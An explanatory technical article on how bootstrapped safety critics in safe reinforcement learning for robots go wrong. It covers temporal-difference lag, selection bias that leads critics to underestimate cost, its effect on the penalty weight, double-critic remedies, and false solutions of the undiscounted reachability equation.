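# How Bootstrapped Safety Critics Fail: Bias, Variance and Compounding Error in Learned Constraint Estimates

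## What a safety critic is and how bootstrapping trains it

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how much danger lies ahead of an agent. It takes the agent's current situation, and usually the action the agent is about to take, and returns a number. That number can be the expected amount of damage, the probability of failure, or the worst value that some measure of danger will reach. Much of the work on safety critics comes from robotics, where the agent might be a walking robot or a racing car and the number helps decide which actions are allowed. The training methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and observing the results.

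At each time step, the agent is in a state s (for a robot, its position, speed and camera images) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r for progress on the task and a cost c for damage. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Future costs on an endless run could add up to infinity, so each one is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step it is away. A cost three steps away is therefore multiplied by γ³.

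Safe reinforcement learning usually starts from a constrained decision problem. In the version that Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with, the agent looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and d is a limit chosen in advance. The agent can't look up whether it is meeting the limit because the costs haven't happened yet, so the critic estimates them.

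### Three kinds of critic

A cost critic estimates exactly the sum in the constraint. Write C(s, a) for the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Then

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[C(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the policy picks in s′. The equation only splits the total into the cost of this step and the cost of everything after it, but most of what follows depends on that split.

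A second kind of critic estimates the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2005, define the risk of a state as the probability that the policy, starting there, ends up in an error state. They then show that this is a cost critic in disguise. Charge a cost of 1, once, when a run hits an error state. The total is 1 on runs that fail and 0 on all others, so its average is the failure probability. The trick needs γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the equation becomes

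F(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ E[F(s′, a′)]

and F is no longer a true probability. At γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain but twenty steps away scores about 0.12. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk can never exceed the real one, so if this kind of critic is off for that reason, it is off in the dangerous direction.

The third kind, the reachability critic, doesn't add anything up. It starts from a danger signal ℓ(s), which is positive when the state violates a safety rule and negative, by some margin, when it doesn't. For a car, ℓ could be minus the distance to the edge of the road. The critic estimates the worst value of ℓ on the path ahead:

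V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

A car that leaves the road ten times by half a metre has the same V as one that does so once, though a cost critic would tell them apart. What V offers in exchange is a margin, since a value of −2 means that the car will never come closer than two metres to the edge. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a body of control theory for working out which states a system can still be saved from. (In practice people mostly train a discounted form of the equation, which has problems of its own.)

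### One run down a corridor

A corridor of four cells has a pit at its far end. In the only recorded run, a robot starts in cell 1, moves one cell to the right per step, and falls in. A failure-probability critic with γ = 0.9 starts with every estimate at 0. To update these estimates, training needs a target for each one.

The Monte Carlo target is calculated from the record alone, without using the critic's own estimates. Cell 4 was one step from the pit, so its target is 0.9. Cell 3 was two steps away, so its target is 0.9² = 0.81, and so on back to 0.656 for cell 1.

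Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds the target out of the critic itself. For any cell before the pit, the one-step target is 0.9 times the critic's current estimate for the next cell. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as updating value estimates with other learned estimates instead of waiting for complete returns, and the name for it is bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the resampling method that statisticians call by the same name.)

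Suppose training goes over the run repeatedly. Each pass computes every cell's TD target from the previous pass's estimates, then replaces those estimates with the targets.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo target | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD target, pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TD target, pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD target, pass 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
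| TD target, pass 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD target, pass 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the target for cell 4 is 0.9 × 0 = 0, even though the robot fell in on the next step. The failure signal moves back one cell per pass, and the two methods first give the same value for cell 1 after five passes.

With a threshold of 0.2 between safe and unsafe, the critic would have rated cell 1 safe for four passes, even though a fall was certain to follow. This error is called a false-safe. The opposite error is a false alarm, where the critic gives an unsafe rating but failure was avoidable or never came.

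In real training, critics normally move only a fraction of the way to each target. If that fraction were one tenth, the first nonzero danger estimate in cell 1, on pass five, would be about 0.000007. Updating the cells backwards from the pit, using each new estimate immediately, would carry the signal down the whole corridor in a single pass, but large critics usually learn from single transitions drawn at random from a large store.

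A reachability critic has the same lag. Let ℓ be −4, −3, −2 and −1 in the four cells and +1 in the pit, and start with V equal to ℓ. The Monte Carlo target is +1 everywhere, because the pit has the highest ℓ on every path. Under one-step backups, cell 4 turns positive on pass one and cell 3 on pass two. Cell 1 rises to −3, −2 and −1 on the first three passes and turns positive only on pass four. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this slow spread as one of two reasons why one-step training does badly on complex robots. The other is that early estimates are mostly wrong, yet each is used as a target for its neighbours.

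### Why people bootstrap anyway

For one finished run in the corridor, Monte Carlo targets are better than TD targets, but they require the entire episode. A TD target is ready one step later, so the critic can learn while the robot is still running. Unfinished runs are common in safety work because people stop robots that look about to fail. If a supervisor halts the robot in cell 4, the record contains no fall, and a Monte Carlo target that treats the halt as the end of the episode is 0 in every cell. The TD target for cell 3 still reflects whatever the critic learned about cell 4 from earlier runs.

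Bootstrapping also makes old data usable. A recorded run shows what an earlier policy did, which may be very different from what the current policy would do. A TD target uses only one recorded step (state, action, next state) and takes the next action from the policy being evaluated. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a method for keeping humanoid robots clear of people, relies on this. It stores many past transitions so that training still includes unsafe and near-boundary states after the agent has learned to avoid them. Learning from off-policy data, meaning data that a different policy gathered, causes problems of its own, which a later section covers.

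Monte Carlo estimates also have high variance because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each return sums many random rewards along a random path. Rare failures make this worse. If a state leads to failure one time in a hundred, the undiscounted target from a single run is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times the failure probability being estimated.

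Bootstrapping reduces the noise by pooling runs. Suppose a side door opens onto cell 3. A hundred runs have passed through cell 3 and twenty ended in the pit, but only one of the hundred came in by the side door, and it survived. The Monte Carlo estimate of the danger at the door is 0, while the TD estimate (ignoring the discount) is 0.2 because it uses all hundred runs. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) show that, for processes with finitely many states, a single coefficient measuring how much the trajectories pool determines the percentage by which TD reduces the mean squared error. This reduction can be enormous or nonexistent, depending on the problem.

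But pooling assumes that "cell 3" captures everything about a robot's situation that affects its risk. If robots that come through the side door are moving faster than the rest, the other ninety-nine runs don't show how risky the cell is for them.

### From tables to networks

The corridor fits in a table with one entry per cell, but there are too many possible camera images for a table, so most current critics are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the target, which is a form of function approximation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) build the same TD-trained critic as a table and as a network. It estimates the probability that a whole stretch of behaviour, such as driving to the next intersection, will finish safely.

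A network shares its parameters across all states, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. This lets it estimate values for states it wasn't trained on, but also spreads errors between states. With a table, TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. Geibel and Wysotzki warned that this convergence is not guaranteed in general with function approximation.

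The side-door problem is also harder to spot when the critic reads a compressed internal code instead of the raw image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies critics of this kind. If the compression gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same code, the critic must give both the same score for the same action. A better critic using that code can't fix this, because the code lacks the information needed to tell the two states apart.

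The learned failure-probability critic took its modern form in 2020, when Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Geibel and Wysotzki had bootstrapped a failure probability long before, with a rule close to standard Q-learning, and the SQRL paper cites them. What SQRL added was a deep network that learns about danger in one setting and then restrains the agent in another. The network minimises

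(F(s, a) − [I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ F̄(s′, a′)])²

where I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and F̄ is a delayed copy of the network that keeps the target from moving at every update. The only safety information going in is the label I. Nobody has to write down in advance which situations lead to a fall, only to recognise a fall once it has happened.

Training has two phases. The agent first practises where failures matter little, such as in a simulator. It then learns a harder task while the critic removes any action whose score exceeds a threshold ε. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time during the second phase, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. They also prove that the agent stays within the threshold throughout, provided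 the critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action it has experienced. This is a very strong assumption, and they state that it does not carry over to their experiments.

### What an error does depends on the job

SQRL uses its critic for two jobs at once, one of which is to constrain training. The usual technique subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the limit d. During training, the weight λ goes up when the estimate is over the limit and down when it is under. Suppose the limit is 10, the true cost is 10.5 and the critic's estimate is 9.5. λ should rise but falls instead, so training puts less weight on cost while the agent is breaking the limit. This shifts the whole policy rather than causing a single wrong action. Wu and colleagues single out this case, in which a small error that puts the estimate on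 the wrong side of the limit moves λ in the wrong direction.

The critic's other use is as a safety filter. The agent proposes an action, the critic scores it, and if the score is too high, a fallback controller acts instead. Here, a false-safe lets a single dangerous action through, while a false alarm replaces a good action with the fallback, which lowers performance. Mootz and colleagues measure these errors separately, as the share of hazards the filter accepts and the share of safe actions it rejects. They define a hazard as an action after which the fallback can no longer recover, so a false-safe may occur well before any visible failure.

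False alarms can do more than slow the agent down if the fallback doesn't work. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen (a different Chen), Francis and colleagues (2021) paired a simulated racing car with a safety controller derived from a simple model of the car's motion. At first the controller braked so readily that the car averaged under 10 km/h. Later the driving agent learned to go faster without triggering it. When the controller did step in at those speeds, its supposedly optimal response, full braking while steering towards the centre line, made the car lose grip and spin. The car completed less of the lap as training went on.

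A critic can also be used only to raise a warning. In the humanoid experiments of Chen and colleagues, a light on the robot turns red when the critic predicts a state the robot can't recover from. Here a false-safe means a late warning or none, and a false alarm mostly wears out the people watching. In their simulated balance task, a critic with one-step targets gave only 22% of the available warning time and scored 49% of the doomed states as safe. A critic fitted directly to the outcomes of complete runs gave nearly all of the warning time and missed about 0.1% of the doomed states. The comparison somewhat favors the second critic, because it relies on outcome labels that are hard to get outside a controlled simulation (Chen and colleagues call it a "miracle baseline"). Still, it shows that a bootstrapped critic can fail to learn much of the information in the recorded runs.

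### A ranking is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses critics, to estimate future reward. Wu and colleagues write that these estimates can be far from the truth and still help, as long as their order is right. For example, if the true values of two actions are 4 and 8 and the critic estimates 2 and 4, the agent still picks the second action.

If the same numbers are costs and the limit is 5, the first action is within the limit and the second is not. The halved estimates still rank the two actions correctly, but both now fall under the limit, so the second action is allowed. A safety critic has to estimate the size of the cost accurately, because its estimate is compared with a fixed limit.

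If the critic were wrong by the same factor everywhere, moving the threshold would fix it, but errors tend to vary from state to state, and then no single threshold fits. In the racing study, Chen and colleagues compared training rules on two textbook control problems where the truly safe states are known. The threshold for SQRL's rule was 0 in theory, but its results depended so much on the threshold chosen that they reported AUROC, which measures how reliably a critic ranks unsafe states above safe ones, regardless of threshold. The reachability rule scored close to 1 on both problems, while SQRL's rule did reasonably well only on the easier one. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the reachability critic had distances to learn from and SQRL's had only a yes-or-no failure signal. AUROC is a fair way to compare training rules but a poor way to decide whether to deploy a critic, because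 it doesn't measure whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low.

Cheikhi and Russo's second result in favor of bootstrapping, which they describe as a dramatic improvement, concerns estimates of the difference in value between two states. An agent needs these differences to choose between actions, but they don't show whether either action is under the limit.

Even with a good critic, the threshold ε matters because it sets how much risk the agent takes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. The agent took the longer route when ε was 0.05 but crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2, even though random noise was disturbing its steps. An error of 0.15 in the critic's estimate could cause the same change of route without anyone intending it.

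### Every value belongs to a policy

In the corridor example, the danger of being in cell 3 depends on the policy the robot follows from there. If it keeps walking right, as it always has, failure is certain and the correct undiscounted value is 1. If a fallback controller can take over and turn it round, the correct value is 0.

Zhang and colleagues use separate notation for the peak harm that a given policy will run into and the lowest peak harm that any policy could achieve from the same state. A filter needs the second value, or the value of the particular fallback it has, because it must determine whether a rescue will still be possible after this action. A warning monitor needs the first if nobody is standing by to take over. A best-fallback critic gives false-safes when used to forecast what an unassisted agent will do, because its estimate assumes a rescue that won't happen. A critic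 for a reckless policy gives false alarms when used as a filter. The SQRL team ran into this second problem because their stored data included random behavior from early training, and in such data even a cautious action can look dangerous if risky ones came after it. They fixed it by making the critic estimate the danger under the policy that remains once the critic has removed the risky actions.

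Tying the critic to the best fallback makes its value independent of the policy doing the task, so that policy can change daily without making the critic out of date. Ascari and colleagues get a similar benefit because their critic scores each stretch of behaviour under that behaviour's own fixed policy, whichever higher-level policy selects it. A critic for the agent's own policy does go out of date, because each time the agent learns something, the critic's training data describe an earlier version of the agent.

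The filter also changes the policy, so it is easy to record the wrong action in the training data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a critic evaluates the filtered agent if its data pair each outcome with the action that was executed. If the data use the action the agent proposed instead, the recorded next state is one that this action never produced. In the corridor, suppose the robot in cell 4 proposes a step to the right and the filter holds it still. The step right is then logged as leaving the robot unharmed in cell 4. A critic that learns from enough entries like this will score walking into the pit as safe.

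## Underestimated danger from minimising over noisy estimates

Even a critic trained on correctly logged actions can converge to estimates of danger that are far too low. Training often estimates the danger of the safest way to continue from a state by taking the lowest estimate among the possible next actions. Some of those estimates are too low by chance, and the lowest is especially likely to be one of them.

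Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 2, and the critic independently estimates each at 1.9 or 2.1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 2.1 only when both come out high. That happens one time in four, so the lower estimate averages 1.95, an error called selection bias.

The general argument takes one line. Write Ĉ(s, a) for the critic's estimate and C(s, a) for the true cost, and let the noise in each estimate average zero. Let a* be the action that is truly cheapest. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for a*, so

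E[min Ĉ(s, a)] ≤ E[Ĉ(s, a*)] = C(s, a*) = min C(s, a)

with both minimums taken over the actions. The two sides are equal only if no other action ever gets a lower estimate than a*. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve, and it doesn't have to be independent from one action to the next.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived this bias for reward in Q-learning, whose target is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, so Q-learning overestimates reward. Treating a cost as a negative reward turns the maximum into a minimum and the overestimate into an underestimate. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, connects the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated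 the prize the most. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in algorithms that learn to choose actions.

### From 2 down to 1.07

A bias of a few hundredths would hardly matter if it happened once, but bootstrapping feeds it back into the next target. Suppose every action incurs a cost of 0.2 at each step and the episode never ends. With γ = 0.9, the true discounted cost is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 for every state and action. Each state has four actions, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

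The lowest of four such estimates is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the true value, which makes it low by 0.103. If the estimates start out centred on 2, the first target averages 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.897 = 1.907. The next backup then starts from estimates centred on 1.907 and takes the lowest of those. The error b stops growing when each backup reproduces it:

b = 0.9 × (b + 0.103), which gives b ≈ 0.93

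So the critic settles at about 1.07, which means noise of 5% has produced an error of 46%. With a safety limit of 1.5, its average estimate drops below the limit on the eighth backup, and from then on it rates every action as acceptable, although every action is a third over the limit.

The number of actions matters too:

| Actions per state | Lowest estimate is low by | Error after many backups | Critic's final estimate |
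|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

Two actions are enough to bring the estimate below the limit. Thrun and Schwartz show that when noise is uniform between −e and +e and n actions are equally good, each target is off by exactly γe(n − 1)/(n + 1). Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has e = 0.173, which gives an error of 0.094 for four actions. The normal noise above gives 0.093, so the shape of the noise makes little difference here.

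Repeated backups can turn a small error in the minimum into a large one by multiplying it by γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, an error of about 0.1 in the minimum would push the estimates down by about 10. If the true cost were 2, the critic would settle on a negative cost, which is impossible when no step has a negative cost. Thrun and Schwartz saw the equivalent overestimation of rewards in a simulated robot navigation task. With one of the six function approximators they tested, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no run could earn more than 1.

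### Where the bias is largest

These figures are a worst case because all the actions are equally good. If two actions have true costs of 2 and 2.5, with the same noise of 0.1, the action with the lower true cost nearly always has the lower estimate, and the bias is less than 0.0001. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and a small bias in games, where few moves are good.

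A safety critic underestimates danger most when failure is already unavoidable, because the bias is largest when all actions have the same cost. For example, if a car is skidding towards a wall and neither steering nor braking will help, every action has the same high cost.

A reachability critic also has this problem if it assumes the best available action at each step. Its target is max{ℓ(s), lowest estimate in the next state}, with no discount factor γ to shrink the error as it passes back through earlier states. With four actions and noise of 0.1, the estimate falls by about 0.103 for every step back from the failure. Suppose failure is unavoidable and has a danger value of +1, while ℓ stays well below zero until the last moment. Ten steps before the failure, the lowest of the four estimates averages −0.03, which counts as safe. The danger signal ℓ(s) sets a floor under each target, but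 it measures only how close the agent is to breaking a rule now.

### The same bias without a minimum

A robot's steering angle or joint torque can take infinitely many values, so training can't list an estimate for every action and pick the lowest. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to choose the action. The cost target then contains no minimum. It is c + γĈ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the actor's choice.

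Training the actor reintroduces the minimum. For example, the true cost on a stretch of road might be 2 at every steering angle, while the critic's network fits this flat line with a slightly wavy curve. The actor follows the curve's slope down into a dip, and the next target uses the curve's value at the bottom of that dip.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this for reward. Translated into costs, the proof starts from one policy and takes two small steps of the same size. One follows the critic's slope and produces the policy π̂ that training really gets. The other follows the slope of the true cost, which nobody knows during training, and produces π*. Each step does best by its own measure, so, averaging over states,

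Ĉ(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π*) and C(π*) ≤ C(π̂)

If the critic also doesn't overestimate the cost of π*, so that Ĉ(π*) ≤ C(π*), then joining the three inequalities gives Ĉ(π̂) ≤ C(π̂). The critic therefore either underestimates the cost of the policy that training produces or gets it right. The proof gives the direction of the error but not its size. It also depends on the assumption about π*, since a critic whose estimates start out much too high could keep overestimating.

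To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking robots. They compared its average reward estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes, and found that DDPG clearly overestimated the reward on both robots.

### What the measurements found

Wu and colleagues ran the equivalent check on cost for SAC-Lagrangian, which combines soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy actor-critic method, with the penalty weight λ from the previous section. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated cost on both tasks they show, and the agent did badly at staying within its cost limit.

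Off-policy data can't fully explain the underestimation, although old data do make the estimates noisier, because methods that learn only from the current policy's runs also underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in each update, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with the kind of feedback controller used in thermostats. Using 1,000 episodes for each comparison, they found that both methods underestimated cost "consistently and significantly" across several simulated environments.

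Selection bias may not explain all of the underestimation either, because subtracting the measured cost from the estimate gives the total error, whatever its cause. A critic that starts near zero will also underestimate cost until the danger signal has travelled back to earlier states, as in the corridor. Wu and colleagues found a case of this on a navigation task where costs were rare. Even their deliberately pessimistic critic (a later section covers such repairs) didn't overestimate cost early in training, which they attributed to the rarity of the costs.

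Gao and colleagues explain the underestimation with the minimum in Q-learning and the actor-critic proof, but these may not fully account for their on-policy results. In the training procedure they publish for their own versions of CPO and PID Lagrangian, the cost critic learns from returns sampled under the current policy, and its target contains no minimum over actions. An underestimate still isn't surprising, because the policy moves towards actions with low estimated costs in the latest batch, and the critic may lag behind the changing policy. It is unclear how much of the underestimate comes from selecting actions with low estimates.

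A cleaner test would vary only the pressure to minimise cost. *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of FAITH) came close. It trained soft actor-critic on a one-legged hopping robot with a speed restriction, holding λ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0, where cost has no effect on the actor's training, the plotted error ranges from 0 to about 300 too high. In the three plots for positive λ, it ranges from 0 to about 600 too low, which is the direction selection bias predicts. The agents also learned different behaviour at different values of λ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bias completely. It does show that a cost critic can err in either direction, depending on how strongly the actor is trained to reduce cost.

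### How the error reaches the penalty weight

In ordinary constrained training, λ doesn't stay fixed. A simple update rule is

λ ← max{0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)}

where d is the limit, as before, and η is a small step size. In the four-action example, the critic's estimate of 1.07 is under the limit of 1.5, so λ falls even though the true cost is 2.

Under this rule, a positive λ stops changing only when Ĉ equals d. If the critic is too low by b at that point, the true cost is d + b. For example, an agent with a limit of 1.5 and a critic that is too low by 0.93 would settle at a true cost of 2.43, while the training data would show it meeting the limit exactly. The average violation equals the critic's bias, so more training won't remove it unless the bias shrinks.

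In practice λ may never settle. As it falls towards zero, the actor's training puts less weight on estimated cost, so the selection bias weakens and the estimates can recover. Once they rise above the limit, λ increases, the actor again favours actions whose costs are underestimated, and the estimates fall. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point to this cycle as a source of the large swings they saw in training when they didn't correct the bias adaptively.

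They also found that the estimate can land on the wrong side of the limit for a reason unrelated to noise. The limit applies to the total cost from the start of an episode, but many off-policy methods average the critic's estimates over all stored states. Suppose a run lasts ten steps and costs 1 per step, without discounting. The total from the start is 10, but the cost still to come, averaged over the ten steps, is only 5.5, so the policy would seem to satisfy a limit of 8 even if the critic were perfectly accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues fixed this by keeping a separate store of starting states. Without it, a simulated walker ended up far below its cost limit and a simulated swimmer far above.

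One way to weaken the loop is to keep the critic out of the λ update. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for hovering drones in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They update λ only after a complete episode, using the cost the drone incurred. The policy still relies on the critic to identify low-cost actions, so it can go on choosing underestimated ones, but λ will keep rising as long as the measured cost is over the limit, even when the critic's estimate is too low. The drawback is that each update needs a fresh run, and a single run gives very little information about the true rate of rare failures.

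### Two critics, and which one to use

The best-known remedies for overestimated reward use two critics. In van Hasselt's method, each critic learns from its own share of the data, and one picks the action while the other estimates its value. The second critic's noise doesn't affect the choice, so its estimate for the chosen action is right on average. That action may not be the best one, so the average estimate can be below the true maximum but not above it. When minimising costs, the average estimate can be above the true minimum but not below it, which is an error on the cautious side.

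Fujimoto and colleagues found that this didn't fully work in actor-critic training, because the two critics were never really independent. They shared a store of past experience, and each appeared in the other's targets. So their method, TD3, uses the lower of the two reward estimates:

reward target = r + γ min{Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)}

The lower value may be too low, but they consider underestimating less harmful than overestimating. The actor learns to choose actions whose reward is overestimated, and the error spreads into other estimates, whereas it mostly avoids actions whose reward is underestimated.

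With costs, the actor seeks out the underestimated actions, so the rule has to be reversed:

cost target = c + γ max{C₁(s′, a′), C₂(s′, a′)}

The result in the four-action example depends heavily on the sign. Suppose the first critic chooses the action and the second has independent noise of the same size.

| Value used in the target | Average error in that value | Final estimate (true cost 2) |
|---|---|---|
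| First critic's | −0.103 | 1.07 |
| Lower of the two | −0.116 | 0.95 |
| Second critic's | 0 | 2.00 |
| Higher of the two | +0.013 | 2.12 |

Copying TD3's minimum into a cost critic makes the underestimation worse. Taking the maximum nearly removes it, but only because the critics in the example have independent noise. If their errors were identical, all four rows would be 1.07. Real critics have partly correlated errors. When Gao and colleagues added the higher-of-two rule to PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks, it reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute this to the remaining correlation between the networks.

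Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) make the same reversal in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, but their critic predicts a distribution of possible outcomes rather than one average. Before computing a target, they drop the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions.

However, the higher estimate isn't always better. In the hopping-robot experiment, the critic's estimate was already too high at λ = 0, so taking the maximum there would add to the error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no fixed choice of the lower, higher or average estimate suits the whole of training.

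Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, used the lower of two cost critics. Their agents play video games while a safety filter simulates the next few moves and hands control to a backup policy if a violation looks likely. A higher critic value means more expected cost, so taking the minimum makes the filter more likely to judge unsafe situations safe. They chose the minimum to stop the critics from overestimating cost and making the filter too cautious, although the rule looks like TD3's with the sign left unchanged.

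They have a better case than the table suggests. Their two critics estimate the cost of the policy that plays the game, and that policy learns to maximise score. Nothing in its training looks for low cost estimates, so the bias that the maximum is meant to cancel isn't there. But then the minimum isn't cancelling anything either. The lower of two unbiased estimates with independent noise of 0.1 is low by 0.056 on average, and repeated one-step backups at γ = 0.9 would turn that into 0.51. (Goodall and Belardinelli use longer targets, which dilute the effect.)

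The filter still reduced total violations over 40 million frames of training, from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. These are single runs, and Goodall and Belardinelli didn't try the average or the higher of the two critics' estimates, so we can't tell whether using the minimum let extra violations through.

### When there is nothing to minimise

The game-playing critics do policy evaluation, where the critic estimates the cost of a policy that doesn't depend on the critic. The target is c + γĈ(s′, a′), and the policy picks a′ without regard to the noise in Ĉ, so an estimate that is too low is no more likely to enter the target than one that is too high. In the four-action example, a policy that picks its action at random gives an average estimate of 2 however many backups follow, as in the one-action row of the first table. Individual estimates can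 still be wrong, but selection doesn't push them all in the same direction. A later section covers how those errors build up.

The bias also shrinks if the noise shrinks. Van Hasselt notes that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values under mild conditions, because repeated visits average out the noise. Thrun and Schwartz doubted that this would happen with a neural network of fixed size, which is likely to keep some error however long it trains.

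A critic's noise can bias it towards underestimating danger even when no step takes a minimum, if the critic influences which actions it learns from. SQRL's critic, for example, differs from ordinary policy evaluation because it evaluates a policy that the critic itself has filtered. Actions whose danger is estimated too low pass the filter more often than those whose danger is estimated too high, so the next targets tend to come from actions whose danger is underestimated.

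Selection after training can also cause underestimates. If a filter scores four equally dangerous actions with an unbiased critic and carries out the one with the lowest score, that score is too low by 0.103 on average. The error doesn't grow to 0.93, because it is never used in a training target. A filter that lets the agent try again has a similar weakness. Suppose the limit is 1.5, the noise is 0.1 and an action's true cost is 1.6. The filter wrongly passes it about 16% of the time. If the agent can propose four different such actions, with independent errors, at least one passes about half the time.

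## Discounting and false solutions of the safety equation

A reachability critic can be badly wrong even without the noise that causes selection bias. Its equation, V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}, can have many exact solutions, only one of which gives the true danger. The usual remedy is a discount factor, which makes the solution unique but wrong about distant failures.

### A loop with too many answers

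Suppose a robot patrols between two rooms, A and B, forever. The danger signal ℓ is −2 in A and −1 in B, so the worst value on the path is −1 and both rooms are safe. The equation for each room is

V(A) = max{−2, V(B)} and V(B) = max{−1, V(A)}

Setting both values to −1 satisfies these equations, but so does setting both to +3 or any other shared value above −1. A critic that outputs +3 in both rooms has zero training error, so further training doesn't change it, even though it rates a safe patrol as unsafe.

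False solutions like this one always overestimate danger. In any solution, V(s) is at least as high as both ℓ(s) and V(s′), and therefore at least as high as every ℓ further along the path. The true value is therefore the lowest solution. Training that starts from V = ℓ, as in the corridor, rises to the true value and stops. A neural network starts from random values, and updates can't remove an overestimate once it is in the loop. If an error raises the estimate for A to 0, the next pass moves the 0 to B, the pass after that moves it back to A, and so on.

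The backup would correct such errors if it were a contraction. Take any two candidate value functions, V and W, and measure the distance between them by their largest gap in any state. Write TV for the result of applying one backup to V everywhere. The backup T is a contraction if there is a fixed number κ below 1 such that, for every V and W,

max |TV − TW| ≤ κ max |V − W|

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation then has exactly one solution, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting point. Each backup multiplies the error by at most κ.

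The reachability backup fails this test. If V is 3 and W is 4 in both rooms, the gap between them is 1 both before and after the backup. A cost critic passes because its target multiplies the next estimate by γ, which turns a gap of 1 into a gap of γ.

### Solutions that are only too cautious

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the undiscounted equation and work out what all its solutions look like. They allow only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. Their binary Bellman equation (a Bellman equation defines a state's value through the value of the next state) is

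b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′)

where i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and the minimum is over the next actions a′. An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

One solution is b = 1 everywhere. Castellano and colleagues call it spurious, because it rates each state unsafe only because the next one is. They prove that every other solution can be trusted when it rates a state safe, since such a state has an action rated 0 that leads to another such state, and so on forever. They also prove that no path leads from states rated unsafe to states rated safe.

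These other solutions can still be too cautious. Suppose the building has a second pair of safe rooms, C and D, with no door to the first pair. The equation then has four solutions: both pairs are rated safe, only A and B are, only C and D are, or neither pair is.

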